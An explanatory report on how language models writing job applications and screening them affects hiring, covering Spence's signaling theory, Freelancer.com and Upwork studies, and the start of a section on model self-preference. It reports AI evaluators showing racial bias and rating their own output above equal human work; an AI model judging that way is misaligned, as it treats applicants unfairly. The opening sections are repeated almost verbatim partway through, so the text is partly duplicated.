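# When AI writes the submissions and AI judges them

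## What the loop is and what a submission can reveal

Employers, journals, research funders and online platforms have to choose among more people or works than they can examine closely. Most of them rely on a short text, such as a cover letter to judge a worker or a proposal to judge research that nobody has done yet. For a long time this worked partly because good writing took time and skill. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to produce a passable letter or proposal in seconds, and some of the institutions that receive these texts have begun to sort them with language models too. Economists and computer scientists now study how selection changes when language models write the submissions, judge them, or both. Hiring is a convenient place to start because economists have had a theory of it for fifty years.

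### Generators, evaluators and closed loops

A submission is anything a person sends in for judgment, from a cover letter to a song. The generator is the AI model that writes or rewrites it. When a job applicant pastes a rough letter into ChatGPT and sends the improved version, ChatGPT is the generator.

The evaluator is the person or model that scores or filters the submissions. Often it is still a recruiter; a model in this role is called an AI evaluator. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models as evaluators and compared how they treated matched applicants of different race and gender. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the test from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in callbacks, while the racial gap among newer models tended to be in the opposite direction. Bias can evidently differ between models, so a result about "AI screening" means little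 without the model's name and date.

In a closed loop, AI both produces the submissions and judges them. For example, ChatGPT writes an applicant's letter, another language model scores it for the employer, and a person sees only the top few. In one-sided AI use, AI either writes or judges, and people do the other. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a one-sided case on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com. Workers gained AI writing tools while people still chose whom to hire, and tailored proposals stopped predicting who would finish the job. A closed loop can add other problems, such as self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by people or other models.

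### Why a costly letter is informative

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so hiring is in effect buying a lottery ticket. The employer can see attributes the applicant cannot control, such as age, which Spence calls indices, and attributes the applicant can change at a cost, such as education, which he calls signals. To cover papers and songs as well as people, this report uses "signal" more broadly to mean any feature of a submission from which the evaluator can learn something about hidden quality.

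Spence's critical assumption is that a signal costs good applicants less than bad ones. Otherwise, it can't separate them. If the signal costs everyone the same and brings the same reward, all applicants make the same choice and look alike.

In an invented example, four people apply to an employer for two places. Two are able and two are less able, but the employer cannot tell which are which. A place is worth 30 to whoever gets it. Writing a good letter takes time and trouble equivalent to 10 for an able applicant and 40 for a less able one. The employer gives the places to people who send good letters. An able applicant who writes one gains 30 − 10 = 20. A less able applicant would lose at least 10 by writing one, and so does not write one. Only the two able applicants send letters, and both get places. The new staff turn out to be able, which confirms the employer's belief that good letters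 come from able people. Spence calls this an equilibrium, meaning that beliefs lead to behaviour that confirms them.

If AI cuts the cost of a good letter to 1 for everyone, all four applicants write one, because an even chance of a place is worth 15 on average. The employer receives four good letters and can do no better than choose at random, so the chance of picking an able applicant falls from 100% to 50%. This is signal collapse, the loss of most or all of a signal's power to predict quality.

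Applicants will keep sending letters afterwards as long as the employer rejects anyone who doesn't. Spence found that an education requirement for a job can persist in the same way, with everyone bearing the cost of meeting it, even when it conveys no information. Lowering the cost of a letter also encourages applicants with little chance of a place. At a cost of 10, an able applicant needs better than a one-in-three chance to make the letter worthwhile, but at a cost of 1, anything better than one in thirty is enough. We would therefore expect more applications per place as well as less informative ones.

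### Unequal access, and help with telling the truth

The collapse in the example comes from AI that helps everyone equally over a fixed bar. Other kinds of AI give other results.

Suppose only one able and one less able applicant can afford the tool. At first three people write letters, because the able applicant without AI still finds a two-in-three chance worth the 10 it takes to write one. But if employers get used to polished letters and raise their standards until writing a good one by hand takes anyone 40, only the two applicants with the tool will write. Employers can then tell from a letter who has access to AI but not who is able, and the able applicant without the tool has no chance.

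In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) build a general model of this problem. Their applicants differ in "manipulation ability", the ability to produce favourable materials easily, which has no value to the employer. A surgeon's skill at polishing a résumé with AI, they point out, need not reflect skill at surgery. They prove that as this ability varies more widely among applicants with the same visible record, the benefit of reading their materials shrinks towards zero under any hiring rule. The proof assumes that, among applicants with the same visible record, manipulation ability is unrelated to hidden quality. Relaxing this assumption can reverse the result.

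Suppose the letters are handwritten again, but one of the two able applicants writes badly, so a good letter takes that person 40 units of effort too. The employer receives only one letter and fills the second place by lot from the other three applicants, only one of whom is able. Now suppose applicants can use an AI that can only state true facts clearly. The able applicants have real achievements to describe, so a good letter takes each of them 1 unit of effort. The less able would still have to invent theirs, which would take 40. Both able applicants write and get places, so AI has made the letter more informative.

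There is field evidence for something like this. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, contrast the "signaling view" that good writing is itself a sign of ability with the "clarity view" that it helps employers see a jobseeker's ability. In June and July 2021 they randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers on an online labour market a tool that flagged errors and suggested fixes. Employers, who were human, hired the assisted jobseekers 8% more often and at wages 10% higher. If the tool had hidden a useful signal, employers should have been disappointed with the people they hired, but their private ratings showed no sign of this. I would not generalise far from this result, because the tool could not write a paragraph or answer a prompt, as a generator can.

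## What the loop is and what a submission can reveal

Employers, journals, research funders and online platforms have to choose among more people or works than they can examine closely. Most of them rely on a short text instead, such as a worker's cover letter or a proposal for research that nobody has done yet. For a long time this worked partly because good writing took time and skill. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone can produce a passable letter or proposal in seconds, and some of the institutions that receive these texts have begun to sort them with language models. Economists and computer scientists now study what happens to selection when language models do the writing, the judging or both. Hiring is a convenient place to start because economists have been developing theories of it for more than fifty years.

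### Generators, evaluators and closed loops

A submission is anything a person sends in for judgment, from a cover letter to a song. The generator is the AI model that writes or rewrites it. When a job applicant pastes a rough letter into ChatGPT and sends the improved version, ChatGPT is the generator.

The evaluator is the person or model that scores or filters the submissions. It is often still a human recruiter; a model in this role is called an AI evaluator. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models as evaluators and compared how they treated matched applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the test from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in callbacks, while the racial gap among newer models tended to be in the opposite direction. Because bias can differ between models, a result about "AI screening" is hard to interpret without the model's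 name and date.

In a closed loop, AI both writes the submissions and judges them. For example, an applicant uses ChatGPT to write a cover letter, the employer's software uses another language model to score it, and a human sees only the top few letters. In one-sided AI use, AI either writes or judges, and people do the other part. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a one-sided case on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com. After workers gained AI writing tools, people still chose whom to hire, but tailored proposals no longer predicted who would finish the job. A closed loop can add problems of its own, such as self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by people or other models.

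### Why a costly letter is informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so hiring is in effect buying a lottery ticket. Spence uses "indices" for the visible attributes an applicant cannot control, such as age, and "signals" for those the applicant can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education. This report uses "signal" more broadly, so that it covers papers and songs as well as people, to mean any feature of a submission that gives the evaluator information about hidden quality.

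Spence's critical assumption is that a signal costs good applicants less than bad ones. The signal can't separate them without this difference, because applicants who face the same cost and the same reward make the same choice and look alike.

In an invented example, four people apply for two places. Two are able and two are less able, but the employer cannot tell which are which. A place is worth 30 to whoever gets it. The time and trouble of writing a good letter amount to 10 for an able applicant and 40 for a less able one. The employer gives the places to people who send good letters. An able applicant who writes one gains 30 − 10 = 20, while a less able applicant would lose at least 10 and so doesn't write one. Only the two able applicants send good letters, and they get the places. Their work then confirms the employer's belief that good letters come from able people. This is what Spence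 means by an equilibrium, in which beliefs lead to behaviour that confirms them.

If AI cuts the cost of a good letter to 1 for everyone, all four applicants will write one, because each then has an even chance of a place, worth 15 on average. The employer receives four good letters and can do no better than choosing at random, so the chance of picking an able applicant falls from certainty to one half. This is signal collapse, the loss of most or all of a signal's power to predict quality.

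Applicants have reason to keep sending letters afterwards as long as the employer turns away anyone who doesn't. Spence found that an education requirement for a job can likewise persist, with everyone bearing the cost of meeting it, while conveying no information. Lowering the cost of a letter also encourages people with little chance of a place to apply. At a cost of 10, a letter is worthwhile for an able applicant only if the chance of a place is better than one in three, while at a cost of 1 the chance need only be better than one in thirty. The lower cost would therefore probably lead to more applications per place as well as less informative ones.

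### Unequal access, and help with telling the truth

The collapse in the example depends on the assumption that AI lets everyone meet the same standard at the same price.

Suppose that only one able and one less able applicant can afford the tool. At first three people write, because the able applicant without AI still finds a two-in-three chance worth an effort of 10. But if employers get used to polished letters and raise their standards until writing a good one by hand takes anyone an effort of 40, only the two applicants with the tool will write. A letter then shows who has access to AI but not who is able, and the able applicant without the tool has no chance.

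Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, build a general model of this problem. Their applicants differ in what they call manipulation ability, the ability to produce favourable materials easily, which has no value to the employer. They point out that a surgeon's skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect skill at surgery. They prove that as manipulation ability varies more widely among applicants with the same visible record, the benefit of reading their materials shrinks towards zero under any hiring rule. The proof assumes that, among people with the same record, manipulation ability is unrelated to hidden quality. AI that especially helps able people would violate this assumption.

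Suppose the letters are handwritten again, but one of the two able applicants writes badly, so a good letter costs that person 40 too. Only the other able applicant writes, and the employer fills the second place at random from the remaining three, only one of whom is able. Now suppose the applicants get an AI that can only state true facts clearly. The able applicants have real achievements to describe, so a good letter costs each of them 1. The less able would still have to invent theirs, at a cost of 40. Both able applicants write and get places, so the letter is more informative with AI than it was without it.

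Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) report field evidence for something like this in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*. They contrast a "signaling view", in which good writing is a sign of ability, with a "clarity view", in which good writing only helps an employer see ability. In June and July 2021 they randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers on an online labour market a tool that flagged errors and suggested fixes. Employers hired the assisted jobseekers 8% more often, and paid those they hired 10% more. If the tool had hidden a useful signal, the employers should have been disappointed, but their private ratings showed no sign of it. The finding probably does not apply to ChatGPT, because this tool could not answer prompts or write paragraphs.

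Whether AI clarifies or obscures depends, according to Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, on who gets the most help from it. They write the quality of a pitch as

s = a + eₙ + G·e_g + ε

where a is the writer's effort, eₙ the writer's expertise, e_g the boost that AI gives to that particular writer, and ε noise. G is 1 when AI is available and 0 when it is not. The evaluator wants to know eₙ and sees only s. If the boost were identical for everyone, an evaluator who knew that AI was available could subtract it and lose nothing. (The four letters collapse because each is either good or not, with no room above the bar.) A boost that varies from person to person without regard to expertise acts as extra noise. Accuracy rises when the boost is strongly tied to expertise, so that experts pull well clear of everyone else.

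In 2023 Cowgill and his co-authors tested this with 343 people, who wrote cover letters or start-up pitches first without ChatGPT and then with it. Each person wrote in a field they knew and in one they did not. Human evaluators with relevant experience guessed which writers were experts. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% overall, but among writers from non-English-speaking countries it helped experts more than non-experts, and errors fell.

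The overall figure needs some care because it is based on the evaluators' uncertainty and on errors measured on a logarithmic scale. The average squared error barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.31, and chance could explain the difference. Half the writers were experts, so an evaluator who answered "50% likely" every time would have scored 0.25, a lower error than the evaluators'. The pitches were a poor guide to expertise even before the writers used ChatGPT, so there was little signal to lose. Finding out whether a signal has collapsed requires measuring how well it worked beforehand.

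### Gaming

Gaming means raising a score without raising the quality that the evaluator wants to measure. An applicant is gaming if they have AI add phrases to a letter that a screening model happens to reward, but not if they have AI clarify a confusing account of real work. Both changes raise the score, so a higher score can't establish gaming without a separate check on quality, such as how well the person later does the job.

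Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) formalize the idea in *Performance Manipulation*. Contestants in their model divide their work between creative effort, which is more productive for people with expertise, and mechanistic effort, meaning routine tasks that are equally productive for everyone and that AI makes more productive. The employer wants creative effort but observes only the total. While AI is weak, abler people still score higher. Once it is strong enough, routine effort crowds out creative effort, a given score becomes equally hard for everyone to reach, and Spence's condition fails. Competition worsens the problem because weaker contestants put effort into routine work that they would not have done without rivals.

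The model was tested on nearly 1,500 pieces of code from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Stronger contestants used a clearly higher number of creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of mechanistic techniques. The contests took place before the surge in generative AI, so the results support the half of the model in which screening still works, while the collapse remains a prediction.

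### Arms races

A simple example shows why people would keep paying for AI help that leaves them no better off. Two equally good applicants compete for one place worth 30. AI help costs 1 and produces a polished letter, which beats an unpolished one. A coin toss settles ties. Each cell of the table gives the applicant's average gain, then the rival's.

| | Rival writes unaided | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
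| **Applicant writes unaided** | 15, 15 | 0, 29 |
| **Applicant uses AI** | 29, 0 | 14, 14 |

Using AI raises the applicant's payoff from 15 to 29 if the rival doesn't use it, and from 0 to 14 if the rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both use AI. They still rank equally, but each is worse off by 1.

The table explains why adoption spreads, but it covers only one round of choices. In an arms race, both sides repeatedly use resources to respond to each other's last move. Evidence of one would be a dated sequence of these responses. For example, applicants start using AI, employers demand something harder to fake, applicants find AI that helps with that, and employers respond again. Even a steep rise in AI use would show only the first of these steps.

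Several studies show how employers first respond when applicants use AI. The evaluators in the ChatGPT experiment said they would pay 6–9% more for costlier evidence, such as a background check, when writers had AI. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers relied more on work histories after a cover-letter tool was introduced, and Qiu and colleagues describe technology and law firms replacing take-home tests with live, supervised ones. Some of these responses may end the back-and-forth between applicants and employers. A work history is close to what Spence calls an index, since nobody can go back and change it, and an applicant who can't easily improve it has no obvious next step short of lying.

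### Whose gains and costs count

Welfare is the value of the resulting selections minus everyone's costs of writing and judging, so a signal collapse can raise it. In the example with four applicants, the two able ones spend a total of 20 on letters before AI, and the employer gets two able workers. After AI, all four letters together cost 4, and the employer gets one able worker on average. This saves 16 on writing but replaces, on average, one able worker with a less able one. Welfare therefore rises if the difference in value between those two workers is less than 16 and reading two extra letters costs almost nothing.

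Spence gives a starker example in which half the workers produce 2, half produce 1, and education adds nothing to what either group can do. Without education as a signal, employers pay everyone 1.5. With it, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive get 2 but must spend more than 0.5 on schooling, so everyone ends up with less than 1.5. Spence accepts the objection that this example leaves out the value of putting the right people in the right jobs.

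Employers have little reason to take all this into account, because applicants bear the cost of applying. In the model that Qian and Yu analyse, an employer who cares only about the quality of hires may keep requiring materials that no longer affect who gets hired, and the cost to applicants can approach the entire value of the job. Some applicants' gains can also mean losses for others. Wiles and colleagues say their experiment cannot measure how many unassisted jobseekers lost work to assisted ones.

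An evaluator also wrongly rejects some applicants. In the running example, one able person on average loses a place worth 30 to someone less able. The 30 cancels out in the total because someone else receives it, but the rejected person still loses it, and the worse match lowers the total. Qian and Yu cite work by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) on who is likely to be wrongly rejected. When AI makes application materials noisier, a firm puts more weight on experience and may turn away inexperienced applicants who would have done well. The firm is unlikely to notice, because employers learn how good their hires are but learn nothing about the people they turned down. A mistaken rule for rejecting people can therefore last indefinitely, and a study that measures only employers' satisfaction will miss it too.

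## Cover letters on Freelancer.com after AI made them cheap

On Freelancer.com, AI helps write the applications, but human employers decide whom to hire. An employer posts a small job, such as repairing a website, and gives a price range. Freelancers reply with a bid, which is the price they want for the work, and a short written proposal, which serves as a cover letter. The site ranks the applications mainly by each worker's reputation on the site. In April 2023, it gave paying members a tool that uses a language model to write a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile with one click. Employers cannot see who has used it.

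Galdin and Silbert had access to the site's internal records, including the times of individual clicks. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Nearly two years of the data predate ChatGPT, so they could check how well proposals worked before applicants could generate them with AI.

### What employers paid for a tailored proposal

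To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick answer nine questions about each proposal, scoring every answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions are about the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands the goal. The other four are about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific answers count double, but they count as zero if the worker pasted almost the same text into another application. The result is a score from 0 to 18. Llama played no part in the hiring. In a small check, its scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

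Galdin and Silbert measure effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the arrival of the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, which covered reading the post and writing some 90 words. This small effort was still informative, because workers who took longer sent better-tailored proposals. The pattern held even across different applications by the same worker.

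Employers rewarded tailoring. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26 did, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Among workers who were hired, a score three points higher, or about one standard deviation, was also associated with a five-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Effort explained much of that link, which shrank by about 40% once Galdin and Silbert accounted for the time each worker had spent.

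For jobs posted after late March 2024, the $26 had fallen to $15, and a proposal's score no longer predicted five-star completion. The later sample has only 1,659 hired workers, but that is enough to rule out a link nearly as strong as the earlier one. The timing also suggests that AI was responsible, since employers' response to tailoring began to weaken soon after ChatGPT's release and weakened further when the site added its own tool.

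The proposals' scores rose and became more spread out. The average went from 5.2 to 7.5, and the standard deviation from 3.0 to 4.6. Proposals from the site's own tool averaged 11.9. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer use the difference to judge who had made an effort. Among proposals from the tool, those that took the most time scored lowest. The time spent on a proposal still predicted five-star completion almost as well as before, but employers cannot see it.

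The average number of applications per job also rose between the two periods, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and employers seem to have looked at a smaller share of them. Galdin and Silbert partly deal with this by estimating the $26 and $15 figures only from applications that the employer probably saw. But employers with more applications may still read each one less carefully, which could explain some of the fall.

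### Simulating a market with no signal

These figures don't show whether less able workers started getting the jobs. Nobody observes ability directly, and language models may have changed the work and the kinds of jobs employers post. So Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals from the model.

In the model, a worker who finds a job post knows two things that the employer doesn't. One is the worker's cost, meaning the lowest pay at which the job is worth taking, and the other is the worker's ability. The worker chooses a bid b and an amount of effort e so as to make the following as large as possible:

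P(b, e) × (b − c) − C(e; a)

Here P is the chance of getting the job, c is the worker's cost, and C is the burden of effort, which is lighter for workers with higher ability a. More effort leads to a better-tailored proposal on average, though luck also affects the result. The employer sees the bid, the proposal and some public facts about the worker, guesses the worker's ability, and hires the applicant with the best combination of ability and price, or hires nobody.

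Galdin and Silbert infer cost and ability from people's choices. In a made-up example, a worker bids $100 and has a 2% chance of getting the job. Adding a dollar to the bid would lower that chance by 0.04 percentage points. If $100 is the worker's best bid, the expected gain from the extra dollar (2% of $1, or 2 cents) must equal the expected loss (0.04% of the worker's profit on the job). The profit must therefore be $50, which leaves a cost of $50.

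Suppose another minute on the proposal would raise the chance of getting the job by half a percentage point, which is worth 25 cents to this worker. The worker stops after one minute, so the effort of a second minute must be about as unwelcome as losing 25 cents. Another worker with the same bid and cost reaches that point only after three minutes. Effort must come more easily to the second worker, and the model treats this as higher ability.

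After inferring each worker's ability, Galdin and Silbert average it over workers with similar proposal scores and public records. This gives them what a well-informed employer would have believed about a worker's ability on reading the proposal. They then estimate how employers traded these beliefs off against price when hiring, and find that employers valued one standard deviation of ability at about $52. The correlation between ability and the proposal's score was 0.55, whereas a worker's country, reputation and speed in finding the job post together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

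"Ability" in this model is inferred from bids and time spent, and no one tested the workers' skills. The link between time spent and five-star ratings suggests that the estimate captures something employers want, but that could just as easily be conscientiousness or interest in the particular job as talent for programming.

In the simulation, writing costs nothing and proposals carry no information. Workers compete on price alone, and employers have only the public record to go on. They hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The change also depends on what the workers need to earn:

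| Change in chance of being hired | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| **Top fifth of ability** | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| **Bottom fifth of ability** | +13.8% | +38.6% |

The simulated collapse changes who gets work more than it reduces the total gains from that work. Able workers lose out because employers can no longer recognise them and because their somewhat higher costs tend to make it harder for them to win on price. Average wages fall by 5%, from $108 to $103. Workers' surplus, which is their pay minus the costs of doing the jobs and applying for them, falls by 4%. Employers gain very slightly, because lower wages make up for less able workers. Total surplus falls by only 1%, partly because nobody spends time on proposals any more and partly because the people who now get the jobs give up less to do them.

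These numbers come from a simulation in which the signal disappears completely, and Galdin and Silbert estimated the model only on data from before ChatGPT, so they don't measure what ChatGPT did. In the real market of 2024, employers still treated a better proposal as worth $15. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108 between the two periods, which is close to the simulated drop, but this raw comparison doesn't confirm the simulation because the number of applicants per job also doubled. The model also doesn't include any new ways for employers to find good workers. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job to see how it goes.

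### What changed when the site released its tool

Cui and colleagues studied the same site over a much shorter period, from January 19 to September 15, 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million bids on jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. They measured tailoring more simply, by how much the words in a proposal overlap with those in the job post, giving rare words more weight.

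The tool was available only to workers on the site's more expensive membership plans, so Cui and colleagues could use a difference-in-differences design. They take the change in outcomes among workers with access and subtract the change among workers without it. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a quiet month. The remaining difference is the effect of access, as long as the two groups' outcomes would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

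That condition may not hold here. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks earlier, and Cui and colleagues believe it wrote letters about as good as the tool's. If paying members adopted GPT-4 faster than others did, some of its effect could be mistaken for the tool's. Cui and colleagues have to assume that any such difference had settled within a month. Workers with access also bid far more often, making about 19 bids per active week compared with 2 for the rest, though the two groups' earlier proposals were about equally tailored.

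Access to the tool clearly increased tailoring, by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it increased tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. The effect on callbacks, meaning private chats that employers start with applicants, is much less certain. Access raised the callback rate by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.4%, but the estimate is not robust to modest departures from parallel trends, and Cui and colleagues call it suggestive.

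The result was probably weak because employers had begun to discount tailoring. After the release, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link to callbacks fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool, but it also fell by 36% for those written without it. Applicants who still read the job post and wrote a careful reply by hand therefore benefited less from doing so, because employers could not be sure whether a proposal had been written with the tool. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than newcomers. These comparisons are weaker evidence about the cause than the difference-in-differences estimates, because every employer faced the new mix of proposals, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

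Employers turned instead to work histories. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%, although the link with job offers barely changed. This is bad for newcomers to the site, because the proposal had been one of the few things they could improve.

Yet across the market as a whole, the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a completed project all stayed about the same after the release, as did bids and wages.

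Cui and colleagues also found that workers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's proposals within a minute of generating them. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on editing, their chance of getting the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. This doesn't prove that editing helps, because workers may edit more when a job suits them. But it fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that time spent is still associated with good results.

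### Why the two studies suggest different losses

Cui and colleagues count how many jobs employers fill and find little change, while Galdin and Silbert simulate who fills them and find that the most able workers lose nearly a fifth of their jobs. In the simulation, the share of posts that lead to a hire falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%, which would be hard to detect in a few months of data. Steady match rates are therefore roughly what the simulation predicts, and they cannot show that employers kept finding equally good people. Completion rates are a somewhat better check, but an employer can accept a finished website that they don't think is very good.

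The simulation removes the signal entirely, whereas the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% after the tool was released. The full change since 2022 is probably larger, because the callback study's "before" period began seven weeks after ChatGPT came out. In Galdin and Silbert's data, employers were already starting to discount proposals by then.

Without informative proposals, employers in the simulation can learn little about applicants' ability, because the public facts in the model reveal so little about it. Real employers can read old reviews, look at past projects and question applicants in a chat. Reputation came to matter more in hiring, which suggests that employers did some of this, but doesn't show that it worked as well as the proposals had.

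The two papers' wage results are harder to reconcile. In the simulation, wages fall by 5% as workers compete on price, but Cui and colleagues found no change in the five months after the release. Perhaps a partial loss of the signal was too small to move wages, or workers had not yet adjusted. The simulation may also overstate how far people will cut their prices. The most useful evidence would be a direct measure of whether the people employers hired after language models arrived were less able, but neither paper has one.

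### When AI does less harm, or helps

Freelancer.com may be an unfavourable case. In the model of Cowgill and colleagues, AI can reduce an evaluator's mistakes if it improves experts' pitches enough more than other people's. Their formula for the evaluator's average squared error shows how much more is enough:

average error = (1 − ρ²) × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of expertise among the applicants, and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. Cowgill and colleagues plot an example in which expertise and random noise each have a variance of 1, and the boost from AI has a variance of 2. Without AI, ρ² is 0.5 and the average error is 0.5. With AI, if the boost is uncorrelated with expertise, ρ² drops to 0.25 and the error rises to 0.75. If the correlation between boost and expertise is 0.71, the error falls to 0.33. The error is the same with and without AI when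 that correlation is about 0.44, so with these numbers a slight tendency for experts to gain more would not make screening more accurate.

A strong positive correlation between expertise and the boost from AI is plausible. Cowgill and colleagues describe an informal test by the science communicator Cleo Abram, who has no training in art. She and a professional artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and viewers judged them without knowing who had made them. The artist, who knew which techniques to ask for, gained more from the tool. But in their own experiments with ChatGPT, Cowgill and colleagues found a covariance of −0.012 between boost and expertise. Across all the writers, non-experts gained slightly more, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

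On Freelancer.com, the tool helped workers most if their earlier proposals had been the least tailored. Workers whose earlier proposals were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much from access as the average worker. If abler workers wrote more tailored proposals before ChatGPT, as Galdin and Silbert estimate, narrowing this gap makes it harder for employers to screen applicants by their proposals.

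*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad et al., 2026) reports two field experiments on applicants' use of language models for cover letters. The models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but brought no more invitations to interview. The improvements were mostly in standardised passages that have little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written without them. That would reward careful writers wherever recruiters can recognise their work, but on Freelancer.com, employers could not see who had used the AI tool, and unassisted proposals lost value too. Abbas Nejad and colleagues likewise conclude that language models make letters less informative and could make matching less efficient.

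The résumé experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, which tested help with errors, remains the best field evidence that writing help can be harmless to employers or even useful. It does not fit easily with the Freelancer.com data. Before ChatGPT, employers there paid for signs that a worker had thought about their particular job, but Galdin and Silbert did not detect any payment for clear English and the other general qualities. The results may differ because a jobseeker shows the same résumé to every employer. Fixing its errors makes it easier to read without making the jobseeker seem more interested in any one job, whereas a generated proposal makes a worker seem interested in the particular job it was written for.

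### Job posts, credentials and price

Employers can use AI to write too. Galdin and Silbert thought this might well be useful, because an employer describing a job mainly wants to inform people, whereas an applicant wants to persuade. Wiles and Horton (2025) studied AI help with job posts in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, on a platform similar to Freelancer.com. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, employers who had AI assistance posted more jobs, but this led to no more matches. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, add that the AI drafts made job posts more generic and less informative to jobseekers. Here the job post is the submission and jobseekers are the evaluators. Employers may want to inform them, but that is evidently not enough when a passable draft is so easy to accept. A vague post also gives a conscientious applicant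 less to respond to, so it could weaken the applicant's signal too.

Siddiq and Zhang's own research raises the possibility that employers are losing interest in ability itself. They followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, another large marketplace, through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, but did not see any proposals. For each quarter, they used a worker's self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the worker would get. They then calculated how much each of the four contributed to the prediction, and compared work that language models can speed up a great deal, such as translation, with work they can hardly speed up.

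After the release of ChatGPT, the combined contribution of self-descriptions, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the most exposed line of work relative to an unexposed one, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%. The 7.8% fall is less striking than it looks because the four contributions add up to predicted demand by construction. Demand in the most exposed work fell by about 7%, so at least one of them had to fall. A profile also reveals a person's occupation. If clients needed fewer translators, the words in a translator's profile would predict fewer contracts, even if clients cared as much as ever about qualifications.

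Siddiq and Zhang also make two more informative comparisons. Workers with strong profiles used to get many more contracts than workers with weak ones. After ChatGPT, this gap narrowed by about 6% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. Demand also moved towards cheaper workers. This shift was too small to distinguish from chance over the whole period, but in the last year it reached about 8% and was statistically significant.

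Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization. If AI brings the work of weaker freelancers closer to that of stronger ones, clients have less reason to pay for the stronger ones. The ease of writing with AI could explain why clients would stop trusting self-descriptions, but a degree or a long record of good reviews is much harder to produce with a language model. The decline in reputation's importance is at odds with the finding that it counted for more on Freelancer.com in the five months after one AI tool appeared. Both results could be right, since Cui and colleagues looked at who got a callback in those months, while Siddiq and Zhang looked at who got contracts over more than three years.

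How much harm the loss of a signal does depends on which explanation is right. If freelancers now produce similar work whatever their skill, an employer who unknowingly hires a less able one loses little, although the abler worker still loses the job. Galdin and Silbert's data suggest that this had not happened in coding on Freelancer.com, since the time people spent on an application still predicted five-star completion nearly as well as before ChatGPT. But those data end in July 2024, and the move towards cheaper workers on Upwork was strongest in the year to March 2026.

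## Whether models prefer text written by models

On the freelance marketplaces, people still chose whom to hire. If an employer has a language model read the proposals instead, the model's preferences in writing also matter. Researchers have mostly studied these preferences by having a model choose between two texts, at least one of them written by a model.

### Three reasons for the same choice

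Suppose GPT-4 compares a letter written by a person with one it wrote itself, and chooses its own. It may favour its own writing over everyone else's. It may favour AI writing in general, and would then have chosen a letter by Google's Gemini just as readily. Or its letter may be better, in which case the choice is not biased.

Each explanation needs a different comparison. To test whether GPT-4 favours its own text, researchers need several models that judge one another's work, so that researchers can check whether GPT-4 rates its text higher than the other judges do. To test for a general preference for AI text, they need human and AI descriptions of the same thing and a standard for how often the AI description should win. To show that a choice reflects quality, they need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge, such as the correct answer to a maths problem.

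### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer AI text in general. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote their own versions. For products, the models were given the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For abstracts, they were given the rest of the paper and a word limit, because without one the AI abstracts came out two to three times too long. For films, they were given only the title and year, and relied on what they had learned in training.

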